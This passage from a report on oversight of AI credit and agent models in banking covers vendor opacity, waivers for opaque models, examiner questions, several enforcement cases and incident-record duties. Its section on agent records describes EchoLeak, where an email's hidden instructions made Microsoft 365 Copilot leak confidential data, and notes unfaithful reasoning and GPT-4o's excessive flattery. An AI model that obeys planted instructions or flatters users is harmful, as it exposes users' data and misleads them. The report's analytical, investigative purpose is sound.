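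### When a vendor keeps the model secret

If the bank licenses the same trees from a vendor, some of these checks become impossible.

| Check | What the bank needs | If the vendor supplies only a score |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Design documents, input list, details of the training data | The bank has only the vendor's general description |
| Outcomes analysis | Scores and later repayments | Still possible |
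| Benchmarking | Scores and the bank's own data on the same applicants | Possible, but disagreements are harder to investigate |
| Sensitivity tests | The ability to submit altered applications | Impossible if the vendor fetches the data itself |
| Retraining | Code and training data | Only the vendor can do it |
| Fairness tests | Scores and applicants' groups | Still possible |
| Monitoring | Scores, inputs and notice of changes to the model | The bank can monitor scores but not hidden inputs |

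Most of the remaining checks need months of data. A bank can shorten the wait by asking the vendor to score old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. But if the vendor trained its model on credit bureau records, the model may have learned from those same borrowers, and the test would then overstate the model's accuracy.

A vendor can also change the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing rules require firms to follow a process for model changes but do not make clear what counts as a change in an AI model, and that some complex models may update automatically as new data arrive. After an update, the bank's earlier evidence concerns a different model. A contract that requires notice of every update and keeps the old version available for comparison would solve much of this problem without revealing the vendor's method.

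Some jurisdictions require independent third parties to validate models, but vendors may refuse to tell those validators how a model works. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, such as large language models, includes a form on which developers document the information they must share. This form helps a bank that rents a language model, but not one that licenses an ordinary credit score.

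A lender keeps its legal duties even when a vendor keeps its model secret. In *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026), Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, says that a lender must have a reason to put in a refusal notice and can't answer that the model is a black box. A lender that receives only a score could pass every outcomes test and still be unable to write an accurate notice.

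### Conditional permission for opaque models

In a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed changes to the rules on model risk that would allow some models a firm cannot fully explain, under conditions that get stricter as the risk increases. The proposals are their own and do not bind supervisors.

A firm would first set a standard of explainability for each use of a model. The standard would be highest where customers or regulators need reasons for a decision, or where errors could be expensive. For critical decisions, supervisors could require either an inherently interpretable model or informative explanations of a complex one. Firms might have to use several explanation methods. Developers would also have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones across scenarios with substantially different inputs.

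A model that fell short of the standard could get a waiver if the shortfall was limited and its performance was "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. Supervisors would also consider how risky the use was. In return, the firm might have to accept frequent retesting, some of it by outsiders, along with continuous monitoring, tighter data management and human oversight. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions. For uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

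Supervisors could restrict complex capital models to certain types of loan, or limit how far these models can reduce the capital a bank must hold. Basel III, the international standard, already has such a limit, called the output floor. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the regulators' standard formula but €50 billion under the bank's own models. The Basel floor of 72.5% raises the bank's figure to €72.5 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models but give no number. A floor of 85%, for example, would raise the figure to €85 billion. If the bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, it would hold €4 billion with no floor, €5.8 billion with the Basel floor and €6.8 billion with the 85% floor.

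Unlike the other safeguards, a capital floor works even if nobody has found the model's fault. It limits how much capital a bank can save by using a wrong model, though it doesn't correct the model.

### Objections to waivers and safeguards

Banks could object that the conditions remove much of the benefit of a better model. In the floor example, a more accurate model that reduced the bank's own estimate from €50 billion to €45 billion would not reduce its required capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue similarly that an outright ban would leave firms with little reason to develop good models for managing risk. They also warn that overly strict demands for explanation could hold back useful innovation.

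Supervisors have reasons to be wary of waivers. A firm shows that its model performs better by testing it on borrowers whose outcomes are known, but explanations are most valuable in conditions the firm hasn't yet faced. Two models can be equally accurate for five years and then differ sharply in the first recession. Testing them on varied hypothetical scenarios helps, but there are no real outcomes to compare with their predictions.

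A firm could also make its complex model look necessary by comparing it with a weak alternative, such as a plain logistic regression instead of an explainable boosting machine (EBM). The proposal asks for comparisons but doesn't specify how much effort a firm must put into the simpler model. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have questioned the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones.

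Human oversight is the weakest of the proposed safeguards because people in the experiments often followed wrong advice or left a biased model uncorrected. Repeat testing is more dependable, but it mainly finds inconsistent results and can miss errors the model makes consistently.

To halt a model automatically, a bank needs a trigger and a replacement for the model. Loan losses appear too late to be the trigger, so the bank would have to use changes in applicants or scores, which can be harmless. If it halts a credit model, it must either stop lending or return to an older scorecard that staff have kept in working order. Halting a fraud model could be worse, since criminals could exploit the lack of screening within hours.

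Banning opaque models also has drawbacks, so these objections don't defeat the proposal. They do suggest that a waiver should depend more on independent tests and limits on losses than on a promise that someone will monitor the model.

### What examiners ask

A June 2026 Reuters report on bank examinations was based on three unnamed sources. According to Sexton, examiners from the Federal Reserve and the OCC ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. The sources said the subject now comes up in every examination.

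Examiners want to know whether a system can access or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank can shut it down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards. Quartz (2026) adds that banks must identify who has the power to step in during a failure, show documented backup plans, and explain how they would separate themselves from a vendor whose system was compromised.

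Most of these questions are about how a bank controls a system. A bank could answer all of them well and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular loan. Examiners also use existing rules on model risk and consumer protection, which let them ask for reasons, but the press accounts don't describe anyone testing whether those reasons are accurate. PYMNTS reports that regulators are asking these questions only to better understand how banks use AI.

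Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in April that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". In July, she favoured a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). This approach matches scrutiny to risk, but the lighter treatment is safe only if the firm classifies the use correctly.

State supervisors have gone further in telling banks what to expect. On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released a resource to help state examiners assess AI. Its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms. Pape describes the contents as material that examiners may use, which suggests a set of options rather than a fixed test. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026)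 reports that by November state regulators were making AI oversight part of routine supervision, with more concrete expectations about how firms document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers.

The state resource reaches most US banks but leaves out many of the largest, which hold national charters and are supervised by the OCC. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 3,472 state-supervised banks that hold 33% of the industry's assets.

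The OCC's November framework lists sixteen areas for examiners to consider, including testing, performance monitoring, documentation and independent challenge, but none is devoted to explainability. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a faulty AI lending decision remains a credit or compliance problem. The boosted trees in the example would mainly fall under the April guidance rather than the November framework.

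Examiners' questions have less effect if examiners can't act on the answers. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The complaint was about cyber threats that AI makes worse, but the same policies could also make it harder to criticize a bank that has stopped meeting the conditions of a waiver.

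### Explanation tools for supervisors

An examiner who receives a bank's SHAP charts depends on the bank's choice of method, settings and reference applicants. *Project Noor* (2025) describes an attempt to give supervisors their own tools. The Hong Kong centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub leads the project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. One version of the project's description also lists the Saudi Central Bank as a partner.

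The partners plan a prototype that combines explanation methods with risk analysis. Supervisors would use it to check a model's transparency, fairness and robustness. It would show them, in plain language and charts, which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision was to changes. It is also meant to preserve privacy. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their models, and the project doesn't aim to set a definitive standard.

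Noor was still under way when the hub last updated its description of the project in August 2025, and the description gave no results. Independent tools would let a supervisor choose the comparison group and look for faults that matter to the public, such as an approval gap. They would not make SHAP or LIME more faithful, and they would require access to the model itself, which a bank may be unable to provide if it licenses a score whose method is secret. Supervisors with that access could also test the model directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. A trial of Noor should therefore measure how many planted faults its explanations help supervisors find that direct tests miss.

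## Investigations of wrong or disputed model decisions

An investigation starts from a loss or complaint and works back to the cause. Few investigations of financial models become public, but several official reports and orders describe the evidence in some detail. Investigators in these cases relied mainly on code, records and lending outcomes, and used explanation methods little or not at all. The first two cases involve ordinary code that staff could read line by line, so they are a useful comparison for models that nobody can read.

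### Two failures in readable code

The investment firm AXA Rosenberg used a computer model that chose shares largely without human involvement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), describes a component that estimated risks and an optimizer that weighed them against expected returns. In April 2007, the firm launched a new version of the risk component, which produced some figures as decimals and others as percentages. The optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals to percentages but failed to because of a programming mistake. A risk of 3% could therefore enter the optimizer as 0.03 and count for a hundredth of what it should. As a result, risks that many companies share, such as those of a whole industry, had almost no influence on the portfolios.

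Clients noticed that they held too much in certain industries. The firm found the cause only in June 2009, after 26 months, when an employee working on another new version compared its results with the existing version's. In separate charges, the SEC (2011) alleged that the co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet about the error and not to fix it immediately. The firm told clients in April 2010. The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and caused about $217 million in losses.

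Nobody in the SEC's account used an explanation method. An attribution might have exposed the fault earlier by showing that industry risk contributed almost nothing to the choice of shares. A sensitivity test might have done the same, for example by doubling the estimated risk of oil shares to see whether the optimizer bought fewer. Neither would have shortened the almost ten months between the fault's discovery and the letter to clients, during which the firm told one client that market volatility was to blame.

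The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a software failure cost the broker Knight Capital over $460 million. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market, and nobody checked the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On 1 August 2012, the setting switched Power Peg on again on the eighth server. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

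Before trading began, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing a recent update is a sensible first response to a sudden failure. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges.

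Both firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Although they could read all of their own code, one missed the cause for two years and the other misjudged it while its losses grew.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent at Goldman Sachs, which made the card's lending decisions, couldn't explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women.

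The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. A regression showed that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Among the couples who complained, the two spouses often had different credit files, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

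Goldman Sachs also identified the factors behind its decision on each person who had complained to the department, such as debts, income or missed payments. The department found that these decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy. It did not name the method the bank used to identify the factors or describe any test of whether they had actually determined the decisions. The explanations helped to answer individual complaints, but the statistical finding about discrimination did not depend on them.

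That finding doesn't rule out a difference in average limits between men and women. Suppose a lender gives lower limits to people without a mortgage in their own name, and more wives than husbands lack one. Men and women with identical files would get identical limits, so the regression would show no disparity, even though women would get lower limits on average. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past inequality. Its public report gives no approval rates or average limits by sex, so readers can't tell how large the overall difference was.

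The dispute led to a more useful kind of explanation. In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs began to offer some refused applicants a list of steps, such as reducing card debt and paying on time, and committed to approving those who completed them satisfactorily. An ordinary counterfactual explanation includes no such commitment. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

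### The monitor of Upstart's model

Upstart provides a machine-learning model that banks use to approve and price consumer loans, based partly on borrowers' education. In 2020, two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that this could disadvantage Black and Hispanic borrowers. Upstart agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model as an independent monitor, with statisticians and machine-learning specialists.

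The monitor first compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness, because a lender may be able to replace even a legitimate criterion with a less harmful one. The Apple Card regression did adjust for creditworthiness. The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of white applicants and investigated further if the result was below 0.90. For example, if a lender approved 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio would be 0.85. Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was below the threshold. The monitor treated this as a reason to look for a better model, not as proof of a violation.

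*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2021) describes "surrogate" models that the monitor then used to predict a borrower's race from Upstart's inputs. This was the closest thing to an explanation method in any of these cases. The monitor scored the models with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Two surrogates scored 0.495 and 0.480, compared with 0.434 for guessing from the size of each group. The monitor concluded that no individual input was a strong predictor of race.

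Unlike the surrogates described earlier, these did not imitate the lending model's output, so they could show what information the inputs contained but not how Upstart's model used it. The model might combine two innocuous inputs into something that correlated with race, and the monitor acknowledged that it couldn't detect such combinations. The monitor suggested that Upstart keep weighing a more interpretable model against the benefits of the existing one.

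Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a test for age bias. Some inputs predicted whether a borrower was 62 or older, so the monitor trained the model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without those inputs. The inputs still improved the model's performance, so they were probably useful for more than standing in for age. The test required retraining the model but did not require feature attribution.

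The monitor also searched for models that would narrow the approval gap. It was willing to accept an increase of up to 10 points in Upstart's error measure, and it focused on two candidates.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lending partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

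The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew was untrue. Model 2 was also about as good as the existing model at predicting defaults alone. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the existing model before the analysis was complete. The results therefore concerned an outdated version when the monitor published them, 21 months after the parties had agreed to the review.

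According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, but the two never agreed on how accurate an alternative model must be. The monitor chose a margin of 10 points because the existing model's performance could plausibly vary by that much. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly. If changes in the economy can move both models' errors up or down by 10 points, but the alternative is always 5 points worse, Upstart would count a real loss of accuracy, while the monitor would call the loss too small to matter in practice. Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether a difference exists, but neither it nor a perfect explanation of both models would settle how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity.

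### The Earnest Operations settlement

In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle the allegations listed in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). One of Earnest's models used the average default rate for an applicant's college or university, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The state also alleged that Earnest hadn't tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions.

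Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). The attorney general's announcement gives no approval rates, mentions no explanation method, and does not describe how investigators found the problems or how long it took, so it is weaker evidence about diagnosis than the Upstart reports. An investigator could also find faults like these, a named input and a fixed rule, by reading a lender's documents.

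The allegation about human decisions would be harder to check with an attribution. If loan officers had been arbitrarily harsh on applicants with gaps in their employment, a model trained on their decisions would learn to give those applicants lower scores. SHAP could correctly show that employment gaps lowered the score, but the validator would still have to examine the training data to discover that the model had learned this from the officers' decisions and not from repayments.

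In the settlement, the state also alleged that Earnest had sent inaccurate adverse action notices, which prevented applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. An investigator who relied on such notices to find out why Earnest refused people would have started from the wrong reasons.

### Records needed to reconstruct a decision

To find out why a lender refused an applicant, an investigator first has to establish what the system received and did at the time of the decision. Later corrections can hide this. Goldman Sachs, for example, raised two women's credit limits to match their husbands' within days of complaints on Twitter, so anyone who looked only at the new limits would have missed the original difference.

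| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and a log of changes | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Inputs as the model received them | Whether the code that prepared the data altered a figure |
| Source and date of each input | Whether a figure was out of date or belonged to someone else |
| Settings, including the cut-off and any random seed | Whether the same inputs should give the same result |
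| Human overrides, with names and reasons | Whether the model or an employee made the decision |
| An agent's instructions, tool calls, tool results and permissions | Which step failed, and whether the agent should have been able to take it |

Investigators need the longest records for AI agents because agents gather information and act on it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent failures into three types. System factors include training, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors, a term that does not imply a human-like mind, are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

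When the agent in the earlier example misread £3,800 on a payslip as £1,800, the visible mistake was a failure of observation. The stored payslip would show whether the scan was blurred (a contextual factor). A log from the surrounding software might show that the software had shrunk the image before the model received it (a system factor). The bank would fix the first problem by asking for a better scan and the second by changing its code.

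Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an example of a failure that public information can't fully explain. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. To find out which, an investigator would need the full inputs, the model's written reasoning, and records of Microsoft's defences and later repair. But the written reasoning may be unfaithful, as the tests with hints showed.

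Records also have to last until a decision is investigated. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and that some approved customers could arrange for nothing to be stored. US rules generally require lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A bank that relied on its supplier's logs could still have the application when a customer complained, but no record of what the agent did with it. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing records for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, and give help with financial decisions as an example.

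Even with full records and access, investigators may not find out why a model behaved as it did. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

### Replaying a decision and explaining it

An investigator replays a decision by running the same version of the system on the same inputs with the same settings. If the result matches the original, the records are probably complete. To explain the decision, the investigator has to change something and see how the result differs.

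Replaying a portfolio at AXA Rosenberg would not have revealed the fault, because the faulty optimizer would have chosen the same shares every time. The employee found the error by comparing two versions. At Knight, replaying an order on one of the seven updated servers would have produced the correct behaviour, so an investigator would have needed the eighth server, which still had the old code.

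Boosted trees normally give the same score for the same inputs, but a language model may give different answers even with the same settings. Small numerical differences between computers can change which of two almost equally likely words it chooses, so the investigator has to run the model repeatedly and compare how often it refuses with and without the suspected error. Suppose a loan file wrongly includes someone else's bankruptcy, and the model refuses the loan in 6 out of 20 runs with the bankruptcy and in none of 20 runs without it. If the refusal rate were still 30% without the bankruptcy, the chance of no refusals in 20 runs would be less than one in a thousand. The error therefore made refusal more likely, but the applicant would usually have got the loan even with it.

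Replaying an agent's work is also difficult because web pages, account balances and databases change. An investigator can give the agent the recorded results of its original tool calls instead of running those calls again. This works only while the agent makes the same calls. If it requests a different document during the replay, the log has no result to give it.

A bank can't replay a decision if the vendor has withdrawn the model that made it. Suppose a bank uses a rented language model to refuse a loan in March, the vendor retires that version in June, and the applicant complains in September. The bank sends the same file to the replacement, which approves the loan. The March version may have been faulty, the replacement may be less strict, or one of the answers may have been due to chance. If the replacement also refuses, that doesn't show that the same factors led to the March refusal.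 A vendor that changes a model without changing its name creates the same problem, and the bank may not notice the change.

A change log can narrow the search for a cause but does not always identify it. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI thought that several changes, each apparently beneficial, might together have caused the problem. To test this, an investigator needs the earlier version and the ability to apply the changes separately.

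A bank that builds its own tree models can keep every version, along with the code that prepares the inputs. The SEC required AXA Rosenberg to hire a consultant to review, among other things, how the firm retained old versions of its code. A bank that rents a model can ask the vendor to keep retired versions, or run paired tests on altered applications while the model is still available and save the results. If it has done neither, it can still compare the stored decisions for different groups, as the New York investigators did for Apple Card. This comparison may reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants, but it won't identify the cause of one refusal.

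### Duties to report incidents and find causes

Some laws require firms to investigate causes as well as keep records. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report that includes the root cause within a month of the intermediate one. A firm that can't meet a deadline must explain the delay.

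DORA suits a failure like Knight's, which was sudden and obviously technical. It is less suited to AXA Rosenberg's error or an unexplained gap in approval rates, because the systems in such cases keep running as programmed. The deadlines also start only once the firm has noticed a problem, which took AXA Rosenberg 26 months.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is more relevant to disputed lending decisions. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. The provider generally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A bank that develops its own credit model can be the provider. If other EU rules already impose equivalent reporting duties on the firm, it only has to report breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

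Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its status is uncertain because the EU has postponed the rules that classify a model as high-risk. The status of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is uncertain for the same reason. The EU has also postponed the Act's requirements to keep automatic logs, so if Article 73 already applies, a bank could have to investigate an incident without yet having to keep the logs it would need.

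Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence, but it could conflict with the need to stop the harm. Knight's staff had to act within minutes, and every server they changed made the original state harder to examine. A firm can reduce the conflict by disconnecting the faulty system and copying it before trying to repair it.

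The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a common format for incident reports in April 2025. The Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) covers operational failures, including cyber incidents, and has fields for causes as well as effects. National authorities decide whether to use it, so it creates no reporting duty by itself. If they adopt it, a firm that operates in several countries could send similar reports to each regulator, but it would still have to find the cause of each incident.

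*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports is not enough to learn from incidents, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. Public databases provide little to analyse because, as Ezell and colleagues note, they draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, which leave out the logs and system details that an investigator needs. An investigator can use them to count how many reports mention discrimination, for example, but not to find out how many of those cases came from bad data and how many from a badly chosen cut-off.

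### Failures that leave no report

These cases are not a fair sample of model failures. Knight's loss was too large to hide, and AXA Rosenberg's error was discovered partly because the firm happened to be building another version of its model. The Apple Card investigation began with a customer who had a large audience. Most people who complained to the department already had good access to credit and were surprised by a refusal or a low limit. People used to refusals may be less likely to suspect a fault, and if they don't complain, the lender has less reason to look for one.

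Selection also makes it hard to judge explanation tools from these cases, because faults found before launch cause no losses and lead to no official orders. Suppose the tools help validators find 60 of 100 serious faults before launch. Public cases could then come only from the 40 they missed, so the tools would look useless. The public cases would look much the same if the tools had found none of the faults.

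Supervisors could learn more by asking firms to report confidentially any faults they caught before anyone suffered harm, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. Each report would need to state who found the fault, what they were looking for, and whether they found it through an explanation, a routine test or luck.
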